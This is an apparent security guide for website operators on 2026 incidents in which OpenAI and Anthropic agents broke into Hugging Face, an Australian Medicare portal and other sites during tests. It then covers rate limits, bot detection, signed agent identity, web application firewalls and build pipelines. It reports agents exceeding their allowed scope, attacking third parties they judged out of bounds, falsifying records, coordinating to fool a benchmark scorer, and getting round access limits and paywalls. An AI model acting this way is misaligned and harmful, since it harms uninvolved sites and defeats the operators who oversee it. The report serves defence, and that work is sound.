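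The alert on 19 July was about agents in later test runs, which had begun attacking OpenAI's own systems. The staff who responded found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because of the break-in, and its investigators had found an OpenAI hostname and the same outside account. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail of the story.

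OpenAI was somewhat lucky to find out when it did. If the agents had left its systems alone, the company might have taken longer to realise what they had done, although the hostname would probably have led Hugging Face to ask OpenAI about it. OpenAI's statement of 21 July credits its security team with discovering the anomalous activity internally, which is true of the activity on its own network. Forlini (2026) gives a fairer summary in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointing out that OpenAI didn't know about the breach until a week after it happened.

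On 26 May, more than six weeks before the July intrusion, OpenAI agents in an unrelated training run used six exposed tokens to access strangers' Hugging Face accounts. They created a repository there, then set up a small application to relay their web traffic. Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. OpenAI has no evidence that the May activity led to the July intrusion, but concedes that some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

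### What the record rests on

Almost everything known about the intrusion comes from the two companies' logs, which support each other well on the basic facts. Investigators on each side independently found the same stolen credentials and the same outside account, so there is little doubt about whose agents they were. The public depends on the companies and the specialists they hired to know the extent of the damage, because OpenAI and the outside researchers had agreed that the researchers would not investigate it.

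The evidence about motive is weaker. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and some 1.2 million message board entries. They took no payment. OpenAI chose the period they could study and could redact non-public information, though the researchers state that, apart from redactions they mark, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that wrote them, and found that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, so the counts of 1,200 and 700 agents are probably about right.

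Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the researchers gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. The model made mistakes that the researchers didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. The researchers can't rule out that it lied to them. The attacking agents had also falsified records in around 7% of the transcripts, although the falsifications that the researchers found were all small and obvious tests.

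Forlini notes that OpenAI's report omits the exact prompt the company gave the agents, which matters for the claim that nobody ordered the attack. Wijk and colleagues report that the instructions, in effect, told the agents to use only the assigned flaw and that any other approach would count as a failure. If so, the prompt at least implicitly forbade what the agents did. OpenAI also withheld some information about how it had trained and used the prototype, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge how unusual the model was.

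### The Medicare portal

In September 2026, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that an OpenAI agent had hacked a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The breach had happened in June, before the attack on Hugging Face. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the agent reached both public and non-public files. Albanese said the government did not believe at that stage that the agent had accessed personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been affected.

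Albanese described the case in a speech to the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about how slowly the company had disclosed it. He said the disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

The delay is the most useful part of this case for anyone who runs a website. Hugging Face caught its intruder within days and started repairs before OpenAI called. The Australian government learned of its intrusion from the agent's operator about three months after it happened. A public statistics portal probably has far fewer people watching it than Hugging Face, and most websites are more like the portal.

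### Anthropic's cases

After OpenAI's admission, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four such incidents. In each, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds, whereas Claude had been told that its targets weren't real.

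Anthropic's search shows how easily an operator can miss an intrusion. The company first had AI agents look through about 141,000 transcripts, and they found three incidents. In August it came across transcripts that the search had missed, and these contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic had not known for about seven months that a Claude model had entered somebody's system. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious.

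A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported four groups of milder but more ordinary cases. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its own web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local agencies in the United States. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

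Anthropic says the known cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the four break-ins. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic doesn't name the organisations, partly at the organisations' request. But the cases may matter more to an ordinary website than the Hugging Face intrusion does, because of the tasks Claude had been given. The cases Anthropic describes in detail came up during web searches, scientific analysis, form filling and data collection, according to a summary on a Korean forum for AI developers, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). In most of them, Claude couldn't finish the task as given and looked for a way round the obstacle when it should have stopped. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions might have prevented some of the failures, but accepts that people give agents vague tasks every day.

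### An attacker with no motive against its victim

The agents chose Hugging Face because they guessed that it held information that would help with their task. Money, grudges and espionage, the motives a site owner would usually consider, don't explain that choice. Other victims were merely convenient. The agents were looking for a machine with better internet access, and the Modal customer's application could give them one. In Anthropic's October cases, Claude sometimes went after data that properly required a token or a payment.

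If this pattern holds, the most exposed sites are those that restrict access to something an agent needs to finish a job. Data portals, archives, subscription databases and code-hosting platforms all fit that description, and many have had little reason to expect a skilled intruder. The Medicare portal fits it too, but that alone doesn't show what the agent was looking for.

The threat of punishment did not stop the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the activity as out of scope and unethical but joined in anyway. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack, more than 90% took part. Many wanted to help the other agents or thought that the group's research into cheating would benefit everyone. A notice on the site threatening prosecution would presumably have made little difference. The law can still reach the operator, which in these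 cases is a company with money and a reputation to lose. But an operator can't stop an attack it doesn't know about, so legal pressure has to work earlier, by making companies more careful about how they run their agents.

The missing motive also misled the investigators. In its first disclosure, Hugging Face suggested that the attacker was using either a commercial model with its safeguards broken or an open model that never had any. Both guesses implied that a hostile person had sought out an unrestricted model. In fact, the model's own developer was running it and had reduced its safeguards for a test.

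The victim has some advantages when an attack is unintended. The operator wants it to stop and has good reason to help afterwards. The agents may also abandon the attack on their own. One of the main coordinators on the message board hoped that Hugging Face's servers might be connected to its ExploitGym targets, and it seems to have gradually stopped taking part when other agents found no connection. A thief with administrator-level access to several clusters would have had more reasons to stay.

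A victim has to do the same clean-up even if the intruder means no harm, because it can't tell that from the inside. Hugging Face had to rebuild the compromised machines, replace its credentials, hire forensic specialists and advise its users to replace their own access tokens. It also reported the attack to law enforcement. McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, argues that the affair was more about containment than about an attacker. For the AI companies he is clearly right, since better isolation would have kept the agents away from everyone else. But Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI isolated its agents, so for Hugging Face this was like any other break-in.

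### How typical the cases are

The Hugging Face intrusion happened under conditions that most agents never encounter. OpenAI had removed the filters that block dangerous cyber work, asked its models to write exploits, let some of them reason far more than its products allow, and included unsolvable tasks. Tens of thousands of agents ran at once and could find one another. The four break-ins by Anthropic's models also happened in security tests without the usual cyber safeguards.

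After the incident, OpenAI tried to measure how much these conditions mattered by testing how often a model working on ExploitGym compromises systems outside its assigned task. In preliminary experiments, running the model with the harness and instructions of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, could reduce the rate to less than 1% of that in the same kind of test with the plainer instructions OpenAI uses for research models. A second model that reviews risky actions before they happen would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs that OpenAI checked.

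A hundredfold reduction suggests that the harness and instructions matter a great deal, but a relative figure can't be used on its own to estimate how often a customer's agent will break into something. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, and the same reduction would leave seven. Seven agents would probably not have got as far, since the agents built on one another's discoveries, but they might well have got in, because a single agent found both the exposed tokens and the first way into the servers. The reduction also depends on the operator using the production settings, which people who build their own harnesses may not do.

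Anthropic's October cases are a further reason for caution, because Claude was doing everyday work in them. The results were much milder, which may mean that serious intrusions require something like the July conditions, or that they are so rare that finding them would take a larger search. Every case described here came to light because a large company kept and reviewed its agents' transcripts, or because the victim had the staff to notice. Someone who runs a few agents on a rented server and deletes the logs each week would be unlikely to find out about an intrusion.

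## Rate limits and bot detection

Rate limits work against attackers who need to make many requests, and bot detection works against clients that don't behave like people. AI agents make both controls less effective, mostly for reasons other than speed. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, weren't especially fast.

### The token bucket

The token bucket is a common way to build a rate limit. The site keeps a counter, the bucket, for each client. The bucket holds at most b tokens and refills at r tokens per minute. Each request uses one token, and when the bucket is empty the site refuses further requests, usually with the error code 429 ("Too Many Requests"). A client that has sent nothing for a while can send b requests at once, but over t minutes it can get at most b + r·t requests through. With b = 10 and r = 5, a visitor can open ten pages in a burst and can make at most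 310 requests in an hour.

The site also has to decide whether to keep a bucket for each internet address, each account or each API key. If it keeps one for each address, an attacker with k addresses gets k buckets and can make up to k·(b + r·t) requests.

Suppose an attacker wants to try a million passwords on one account, and the site allows five attempts a minute from each address. This takes 139 days from one address, but only 3 hours and 20 minutes from a thousand. If the site instead allows five attempts a minute on each account, the attack takes 139 days however many addresses the attacker uses. But then a stranger can lock out the account's owner by using up the attempts.

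Rate limits also slow bulk scanning, where a program runs the same checks on thousands of pages, and protect a site from overload caused by an attack or a badly written script. In each case, the operator assumes that the unwanted traffic consists of many requests from few sources.

### How fast "machine speed" was

Hugging Face wrote in its first disclosure that AI-driven attack tools operate "at machine speed", and repeated the phrase in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), an interactive replay of 17,613 recovered actions. noze dates the first action to 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last to 14:14 on 13 July, so the actions averaged one every 22 seconds over about 107.8 hours.

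| Date (July 2026) | Recovered actions | Average time between actions |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July (from 02:28) | 3,779 | 21 seconds |
| 10 July | 1,135 | 76 seconds |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 11 seconds |
| 12 July | 3,892 | 22 seconds |
| 13 July (until 14:14) | 1,130 | 45 seconds |

The daily counts come from noze's summary of Hugging Face's timeline. They add up to the total in the replay, which also shows the peak on the third day.

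Even on 11 July, the agents together averaged only about 320 actions an hour, or one every 11 seconds. GitHub allows a single logged-in user 5,000 requests an hour. A person could type commands as fast as the agents acted for a while, though not for a whole day. A botnet, a network of hijacked computers, can go far faster. One with 10,000 machines, each sending one request a second, would send 17,613 requests in under two seconds.

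The comparison is rough because an action isn't the same as a web request. An agent might run a command on a server it already controls, which sends nothing through the website, or start a script that sends thousands of requests. Many of the actions on the first two days were also preparation, taken before the agents got into Hugging Face.

The count of 17,613 also includes only what Hugging Face recovered. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an investigation published in September 2026, found almost a million links that the agents had created on a public link-shortening service. From these links, the investigators reassembled over 80,000 payloads, or pieces of attack code. Hugging Face told them that the payloads duplicated ones it already knew about, so they don't represent 80,000 further actions. Still, the agents probably made many more than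 17,613 attempts.

If the agents created those links evenly over the same 107.8 hours, they made between two and three a second. This is the fastest activity in the public record of the attack, and it burdened a link-shortening service that was not the target. A stricter rate limit at that service might have hindered the agents more than one at Hugging Face.

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) originally gave the peak request rate as "thousands of requests per second". Anthropic corrected this the next day to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". Press reports with the higher figure repeat the original error, which overstated the speed by a factor of several hundred or more.

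Anthropic's full report describes a sustained rate of "multiple operations per second". Its summary calls the rates "physically impossible", which is true for a person at a keyboard but not for an ordinary script. If the AI made three requests a second, spread evenly across the campaign's roughly 30 targets, each target would have received one every ten seconds, about the pace of the Hugging Face attack on its busiest day. Anthropic doesn't report a rate for each target, so the true figure could be well above or below this.

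### Fewer requests, better chosen

An agent can succeed with few requests because it chooses each one based on the last response. In the test with the order receipts, the agent found the flag in 22 steps, including wasted ones. If each step took one or two requests, the whole attack would fit within GitHub's limit of 60 requests an hour for visitors who haven't logged in.

Most of the agents' actions at Hugging Face failed, but the company told Fortune that agents let an attacker test many more paths and replace the failed ones much faster.

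The agents also didn't need to rest. The busiest day, 11 July, was a Saturday, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day of the week. A human team can work through a weekend too, but someone has to pay it. An attacker who hires a specialist by the hour also pays for the time spent waiting for a rate limit to reset, whereas the operator of an agent pays mainly for the text the model processes, so waiting costs almost nothing.

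Groups of agents can also follow many paths at once. Wijk and colleagues found that one coordinator sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed on parts of the work. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with this coordinator. The agents developed coordination conventions such as HOLD and VETO. Much of this effort went into fooling the benchmark's scorer, but it also led to the attack on Hugging Face.

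Botnets also send requests from many sources, but the requests are usually all of the same kind, so a defender who recognises one can look for the rest. This is harder with the agents because they were doing different jobs. If the roughly 700 attacking agents had shared the 17,613 recovered actions equally, each would have taken about 25 in four and a half days. A rate limit low enough to catch an agent working at that pace would also block nearly every real user.

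Counting requests by source was harder still because, as Hugging Face reported, the agents worked from many short-lived sandboxes (temporary, isolated computing environments). Rate limiters generally give each new source a full allowance of requests. Stolen credentials have a similar effect on sites that limit requests by account. One agent found 14 working Hugging Face tokens. On a platform with GitHub's limit of 5,000 requests an hour per account, 14 accounts could together make 70,000 requests an hour.

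Some attacks on websites, such as blind SQL injection, still take a long series of requests, however well the attacker reasons. A strict rate limit can stretch such an attack from minutes to days.

### CAPTCHAs and behavioural signals

Bot detection depends more on how a visitor behaves than on how many requests it makes. Gradient, an investor in companies that build browser agents, argues that most of these checks test whether the user is human. CAPTCHAs test for eyesight, and behavioural systems compare mouse movements and keystroke timing with what a human body can do. Another check looks for "impossible travel", meaning logins to one account from places too far apart for a person to have travelled between them in time.

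Gradient wants agents to get past these obstacles, so it has an interest in calling them outdated. A site owner might reply that the impossible-travel check was meant to detect stolen passwords, not to keep out machines. It can still detect a stolen password when an agent is using it, but it will also wrongly flag customers whose own agents run in a distant data centre.

The agents in the July attack tried to build CAPTCHA solvers so they could sign up for accounts, according to Swarm traces. This suggests that CAPTCHAs hindered them, at least for a time. It also shows a weakness of any fixed puzzle, which an agent with a large budget can treat as a programming task.

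Another problem for sites is that many of their legitimate visitors are now automated. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) reports that more than half the traffic to sites on its network is automated and that AI agents are the fastest-growing part. Cloudflare sells tools for managing bots, so it benefits if site owners worry about this. But the problem doesn't depend on the exact share. When someone asks an agent to book a train ticket, the booking site receives automated traffic from a paying customer.

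Anti-abuse systems look for automation, which makes agents "guilty by association", according to slides on Google's reCAPTCHA service prepared for a 2025 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. Cloudflare argues that sites should care more about intent and behaviour than about whether a visitor is automated, since "there are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans", but it still considers detecting automation critical.

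Knowing a visitor's intent would be more useful than knowing whether it is a bot, but a site can't observe intent directly. An agent that reads a site's API documentation to use the service sends the same requests as one that reads it to look for a weakness. The site can infer intent only from later behaviour, and an agent that makes few requests leaves less behaviour to judge.

sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare — Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) summarises a related difficulty that Cloudflare calls the rate limit trilemma. A system can be decentralised, anonymous or accountable, but it can have only two of these properties at once. For example, a site that lets anyone in without a name or a pass can't hold a visitor to a limit, because the visitor can come back as somebody new. Requiring a login makes people accountable but ends their anonymity. A trusted body could instead issue a limited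 number of anonymous passes, but then everyone depends on that body.

### Signed agent identity

The leading proposal for telling legitimate agents apart is Web Bot Auth, which lets an agent's operator prove who is sending a request. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, describes how it works:

1. The operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps the private one secret and publishes the public one at a fixed location on a web domain that it controls.
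2. The agent uses the private key to sign each request. The signature covers at least the domain of the site it is visiting, and includes the times at which it was created and will expire.
3. The site fetches the public key and checks the signature. It then knows which operator's domain the request belongs to, and can allow it, block it or count it against a limit.

Until now, bots have mostly identified themselves with a line of text that any program can copy, and sites have checked them against lists of internet addresses that soon go out of date. A cryptographic signature on each request is much harder to fake. But someone who copies a signed request may be able to resend it before it expires, so Cloudflare recommends an expiry time of about a minute. If an operator's private key leaks, the operator can only remove the matching public key from its domain, and sites that have stored a copy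 of the public key will accept requests signed with the stolen key until they next refresh that copy.

Companies began using the system well before the standard was ready. Cloudflare published its proposal in May 2025. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current draft, which an IETF working group adopted on 1 September 2026. OpenAI signs its ChatGPT agent's requests, and Amazon's agent service, Bedrock AgentCore, signs its browser traffic. Google signs only some of its agent's requests, calls its system experimental and advises sites to keep checking addresses by default.

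Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai check signatures for the sites they serve, according to Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory*, which describes adoption as "early production" and still niche on the open web. There seems to be no public figure for the share of automated requests that are signed. Rijo puts automated requests at 57.4% of all requests, but that includes unsigned ones.

The most common objection is that a signature proves identity but not good intent. Prosopo's *Web Bot Auth* (2026) points out that a verified agent may still do something the site doesn't want. Cloudflare evidently agrees, since its *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) announces regular checks on whether the bots it has verified obey 429 replies and robots.txt, the file in which a site states which pages crawlers may visit.

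A second worry is who decides which signatures to trust. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* supports signing but objects that Cloudflare controls the lists that make a signature useful. To be listed, an operator must apply, comply with Cloudflare's policy and send enough traffic, and it can lose its place if its traffic drops off. Large companies will find these conditions easy to meet, but someone who runs one small, well-behaved agent may not.

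Signatures also identify the wrong party when a site needs to act against one user. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) explains that an agent may act for millions of people while the site sees only the intermediary. If one of them uses it for abuse, the site has to block everybody or nobody. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports on a proposal to use a hashed user ID, a scrambled code that stands for one user, so that the site can act against a single account behind a shared agent. A new coalition is taking its work on agent identity to the IETF but hasn't named its members.

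A hostile person can still send unsigned requests. A missing signature will be evidence against a visitor only once most legitimate agents sign, which will take some time. Signing could help sooner with unintended intrusions, because the operator isn't trying to hide. If the agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal had signed its requests, the portal's staff could have found out from their logs whom to contact, months before OpenAI reported the breach. Signing would have helped less at Hugging Face, because the agents relayed traffic through other people's services, and a relay may not pass on the original signature.

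### What limits still do

Rate limits remain a good defence for logins. An agent might make slightly better guesses than a script if it knows something about the user, but it can't work out a long random password by reasoning. However, limiting login attempts doesn't stop an agent from using exposed credentials like those the agents used in July.

Limits also make an attack slower and, to a lesser extent, more expensive. An attack that takes 2,000 requests needs about 33 hours from one address limited to 60 requests an hour. The attacker can shorten this by using more addresses or accounts, but has to obtain them, and the site can make accounts harder to open. A longer attack also gives defenders more time to notice it.

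To use that time, an operator needs signs of a possible attack. A client that keeps hitting the limit, or stays just below it for days, is worth investigating even if it does nothing else unusual. Separate limits on sensitive actions can be more informative than one limit on all requests, and GitHub already has one for creating content. Sites could also count failed actions, since ordinary users seldom produce thousands of them in a weekend. Broken scripts do too, so an operator can use a high count to decide where to look but can't tell from it whether the site is under attack.

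## Web application firewalls

A web application firewall (WAF) inspects the content of each request and can block an attack at the first one if it matches the firewall's rules. A rate limit only counts a visitor's requests, so an agent that needs just 20 can stay under it.

### From request to verdict

The OWASP Core Rule Set (CRS) runs inside firewall software such as ModSecurity. With the default settings, a request goes through four steps:

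1. The firewall parses the request, splitting it into parts such as the page address, the headers and the contents of form fields.
2. It compares these parts with its rules. A match doesn't block anything yet. It adds points to the request's score and usually creates a log entry with the rule's number and the text that matched.
3. When all the request rules have run, the firewall compares the total with a threshold of 5. It refuses a request that reaches the threshold and passes the rest on to the application.
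4. It scores the application's response separately and withholds it at 4 points or more. By then the application has already carried out the request.

A match adds 5 points if the rule is rated critical, 4 for an error, 3 for a warning and 2 for a notice. One critical match, or a warning and a notice together, is therefore enough to block a request.

A web application firewall can fail while parsing a request, before it applies any rules. *WAFFLED* (2025) reports that, in tests that did not involve AI, requests got past four of five firewalls because the firewall and the application parsed them differently.

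OWASP CRS advises operators not to raise the threshold. More than 50 rules cover SQL injection, so a real attack can easily score 15 or 20. A rarer type of attack may match only one rule and never score more than 5, so a threshold of 10 would always let it through. Cloudflare sets the default threshold for its version of the rules at 40 and its strictest preset at 25, which OWASP CRS says "will result in bypasses". But Cloudflare warns that ordinary file uploads may still reach a score of 25.

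### Missed attacks and blocked customers

Operators can also choose how many rules to run. OWASP CRS's *Paranoia Levels* describes four levels of strictness. Level 1 should almost never block a legitimate request. Level 2 suits an online shop that handles customers' data, and level 3 suits a bank. Level 4 detects almost every attack but flags so much legitimate traffic that an operator may need weeks to correct the false alarms.

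These mistakes happen because the rules are generic. OWASP CRS's *False Positives and Tuning* gives the example of a blogger who puts an HTML heading in a post. WordPress handles the heading safely, but the firewall's rules don't account for that, and at level 2 the post matches a rule against cross-site scripting.

An invented example shows the trade-off. Suppose a shop receives 100,000 requests a day, of which 100 are attacks:

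| Setting (invented figures) | Attacks stopped | Attacks missed | Legitimate requests blocked | Attacks as a share of blocked requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80 | 20 | 100 | 44% |
| Strict | 95 | 5 | 2,000 | 5% |

The strict setting stops 15 more attacks but also blocks 1,900 more legitimate requests, or about 127 for each extra attack stopped. It wrongly blocks only 2% of legitimate requests, but attacks are so rare that these mistakes make up 95% of the alerts. Staff may start ignoring alerts, and a business that is losing orders may switch the firewall off. The usual remedy is to disable a rule only for the page or field where it blocks legitimate requests, which also leaves that page or field less protected.

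In recent tests, the Core Rule Set both missed attacks and blocked harmless requests. Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models*, tested it at level 1 with a threshold of 5. It caught 113 of 117 working attacks but blocked 15 of 75 harmless requests. That 20% false-alarm rate is far above what the project describes for level 1, but the requests were test cases for two deliberately vulnerable training applications, so the rate on a real site could be much lower. Branco, Cogo and Medeiros (2026), in *Protecting Web Applications using a Multimodal AI-based System*, found that the default level missed 109 of 901 attack inputs produced by scanning tools. Both tests used mostly familiar attacks, so they show little about how well the rules would block an attack written for one site.

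### What an agent changes

A WAF relies on attacks resembling earlier ones, but an agent can study an application and write an input for it that no rule author has seen. The WAF can still detect such an input, because many rules look for the components of an attack, and even a new SQL injection has to contain some SQL.

Unlike a conventional scanner, an agent can use a refusal to revise its input with little effort. This undermines another assumption operators make, that an attacker learns little from being blocked.

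WAFs have done fairly well in published tests, but those tests used old models. *PACEbench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that none of seven models could get past any of three open-source firewalls. *Adversarial SQL Injection Generation with LLM-Based Architectures* (Karakoc and Yilmaz, 2026) used models from 2024 and 2025. Inputs from its main system passed open-source rule-based firewalls at most 5.7% of the time, though one commercial firewall let through about half of the inputs from one version of that system.

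Even a 5.7% pass rate is less reassuring when the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 5.7% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts passes is 1 − (1 − 0.057)⁵⁰, or about 95%. A simple script would do worse, because near-copies of a blocked request will usually be blocked too. An agent that learns from each refusal could do better, but it would still need a flaw behind the firewall to exploit, and it might leave dozens of refused requests in the log.

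It is unclear how well agents adapt after a failed attempt. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., February 2026) reported that agents in security challenges often succeeded on the first try or failed to change course after an error. In *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai et al., June 2026), agents revised their inputs to get past defences on individual machines, though they also set off warnings. Those defences weren't WAFs, and there seems to be no published test of the newest models against a carefully configured WAF.

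Operators can make repeated attempts harder by starting each visitor at level 1 and moving anyone who triggers a rule to level 2 for all later requests, an option that OWASP CRS mentions. An agent would then face a stricter filter after triggering its first rule. But as with rate limits, an attacker who can switch to a new address or account may be able to start again at level 1.

### Attacks that look like ordinary use

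WAFs have never been good at detecting some attacks, such as the use of a stolen password or token, whether a person or an agent carries them out. In the simulated networks of *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), attacking agents relied on credentials every time they moved from one machine to another.

Flaws in an application's own logic are also hard to detect from a request. *BACGUARD* (Ndebugre, 2026) gives an example similar to the unprotected order receipts described earlier, in which any logged-in user can read another user's private book by requesting it by title. The attacker's request has the same form as the owner's, and only the database records who owns the book.

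In Ndebugre's test, a firewall with the Core Rule Set stopped 40% of such access-control attacks and blocked 25% of legitimate requests. These percentages rest on very few distinct cases, because the test repeated five attack scenarios 30 times each, and the number of legitimate requests implies that it repeated only four different ones for the firewall. A fixed set of rules should treat the same request the same way each time, so the firewall probably stopped two of five attacks and blocked one of four legitimate requests. The explanation of why a filter misses these attacks is stronger evidence than the percentages.

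Ndebugre's alternative is a proxy, a program that runs between the visitor and the application. It looks up the owner in the database before letting a request through. In the test, it blocked every attack and at most 0.7% of legitimate requests. But it needs read access to the site's data, so an operator can't simply switch it on in front of any website.

Harmful content can also arrive in an ordinary upload. A file may do nothing until another program opens it, by which time it has passed the firewall. Filtering uploads is especially hard for code-hosting platforms, because a filter that refused anything resembling code would block much of their users' normal work.

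### What the incidents show about WAFs

The agents that attacked Hugging Face got in using exposed tokens and an uploaded dataset. They then used stolen credentials to move between internal machines, and a web application firewall (WAF) doesn't normally inspect that traffic. Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't mention a WAF. The attack shows that agents can get into a large platform by routes that a WAF covers poorly, but not that they can defeat a WAF where it works well. A human with the same tokens and dataset could probably have got in too.

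The Anthropic case in which Claude ran commands on a server might be more relevant, because firewall rules can often detect that kind of attack. But outsiders don't know whether a firewall was in place.

The incidents don't show that WAFs would stop these agents either. An attacker who finds a working password has no reason to try to get past the firewall, so an attack on a site with good filtering but poorly protected credentials might never test the filtering.

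### Temporary shielding rules

A WAF is especially useful when a site has a known vulnerability that its operator can't fix immediately, perhaps because the flaw is in another company's software or the developers are busy. The operator can leave the code unchanged and add a rule that blocks attempts to exploit the flaw. OWASP's *Virtual Patching Cheat Sheet* calls this a virtual patch and recommends it mainly for injection flaws, where the attack is visible in the input.

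A virtual patch can list either the input to refuse (a deny-list) or the input to accept. A deny-list is quicker to write, but it again relies on the next attack resembling the last one. OWASP warns against blocking only the exact attack in a published report, since a small change may get past the rule. Agents make this warning more important because they can produce such changes with little effort.

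An allow-list describes valid input and blocks everything else. If an order number should contain only digits, a rule can block any other character without anyone having to predict the attack. This means an allow-list can stop some zero-days. But somebody has to write and maintain a rule for each field, which is hard on a large site that changes often. Allow-lists also work poorly for comments and other free text, where almost anything may be valid.

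Virtual patches become more valuable as attackers exploit flaws sooner, because an operator can often add a firewall rule faster than it can install and test a fix. The rule can block legitimate users, so OWASP recommends running it in log-only mode first. It also leaves the flaw in place, so an attack will still work if it reaches the flaw by another route or takes a form the rule doesn't recognise.

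### Firewalls that use machine learning

Machine learning could reduce the work of writing allow-lists. *WAPP* (2026) describes a system that learns from live traffic what each field normally contains and writes firewall rules from it. The paper compares rules from a statistical method with rules written by an LLM. The LLM's rules caused fewer false alarms on three fields, but on one of them, a comment field, they let through two of ten test attacks that the statistical rules blocked. The system uses the statistical method by default. This method has no model fees, although the LLM's 15 runs cost only $0.27 in total.

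Other systems use machine learning to recognise attacks. *ModSec-Learn* (2024) keeps the Core Rule Set but learns from examples how much weight to give each rule on a particular site. The paper reports a significantly better balance between detection and false alarms, and the method could drop more than 30% of the rules. Branco and colleagues' system caught 96.9% of the scanner-made inputs, compared with 87.9% for the Core Rule Set. It works from server logs, so it doesn't block attacks but alerts staff after the server has received the request.

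Those results come from the systems' own developers, and independent tests are less encouraging. Karakoc and Yilmaz tried their LLM-written inputs on two machine-learning firewalls, and up to 92% got past one and up to 80% got past the other. Both firewalls were research prototypes, so commercial products may do better. But the open-source rule-based firewalls in the same study were much harder to get past, which is a good reason not to replace rules with a learned filter just because the attacker uses AI.

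Sun and colleagues tested four general-purpose LLMs as attack detectors. The models caught 95% to 98% of the attacks, about the same as the Core Rule Set's 97%, but wrongly flagged 28% to 40% of the harmless requests, compared with 20% for the Core Rule Set. They could usually explain an attack's purpose but were much worse at judging its severity, which they tended to rate too high. Sun and colleagues suggest this may contribute to the false alarms.

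LLMs are slow at screening web requests. In Ndebugre's tests, a single model took about 1.4 seconds to judge a typical request, and a group of models took 2.9 seconds. A version that settled most requests through database checks and called a model only for the rest took about a millisecond. Text that an attacker puts in a request may also mislead the LLM.

### Less noise and better logs

Most hostile traffic is still routine scanning, and WAFs are good at blocking it. The Core Rule Set has a separate group of rules for known scanners and crawlers. Karakoc and Yilmaz cite earlier research in which commercial firewalls stopped 94% of the attacks from a popular SQL injection tool. An agent that uses such a tool to save effort will be subject to the same rules. Blocking this traffic also leaves staff with fewer suspicious requests to examine.

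The firewall's log can help operators spot an agent that tries one input after another, because the agent may leave a series of matches on the same page or field, even if no single match looks alarming. Operators lose some of this record if they turn on early blocking, which refuses a request as soon as its headers score too high, without inspecting the body. Logging also creates a risk, because a user whose password looks like a system command could trigger a rule at every login, and the firewall would write the password into the log each time. OWASP therefore recommends recording the rule, time, page and outcome but removing sensitive data.

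Operators can also run stricter rules without blocking more customers. OWASP CRS lets a site block at level 1 while only logging what the level 2 rules match. The project intends this for finding false alarms before moving to a higher level, but it could also help staff spot an agent that has revised its input until level 1 lets it through.

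## Automated build pipelines on code-hosting sites

A code-hosting site can't refuse an upload just because it contains code, and its build pipelines may run that code. GitHub's pipeline service, GitHub Actions, starts an automated job (a workflow) when something happens in a project, such as a new pull request, comment or issue (a public bug report or request). Anyone with an account can usually post any of these. Slashdot's *Python Devs Document 'De-fanging Dangerous Triggers In GitHub Actions'* (2026) quotes two security developers at the Python Software Foundation, who warn that outsiders can use a few of these triggers to start jobs that may be able to read the project's secrets.

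OpenAI's agents already had a stolen key when they used a draft pull request to start a build at Hugging Face. In two campaigns in early 2026, the attackers needed only a new GitHub account.

### Outside code with the project's privileges

GitHub gives each workflow run a temporary access token, and a project can add its own secrets, such as the key it uses to publish packages. If a stranger's code runs in the same job, it can often read these credentials and send them elsewhere.

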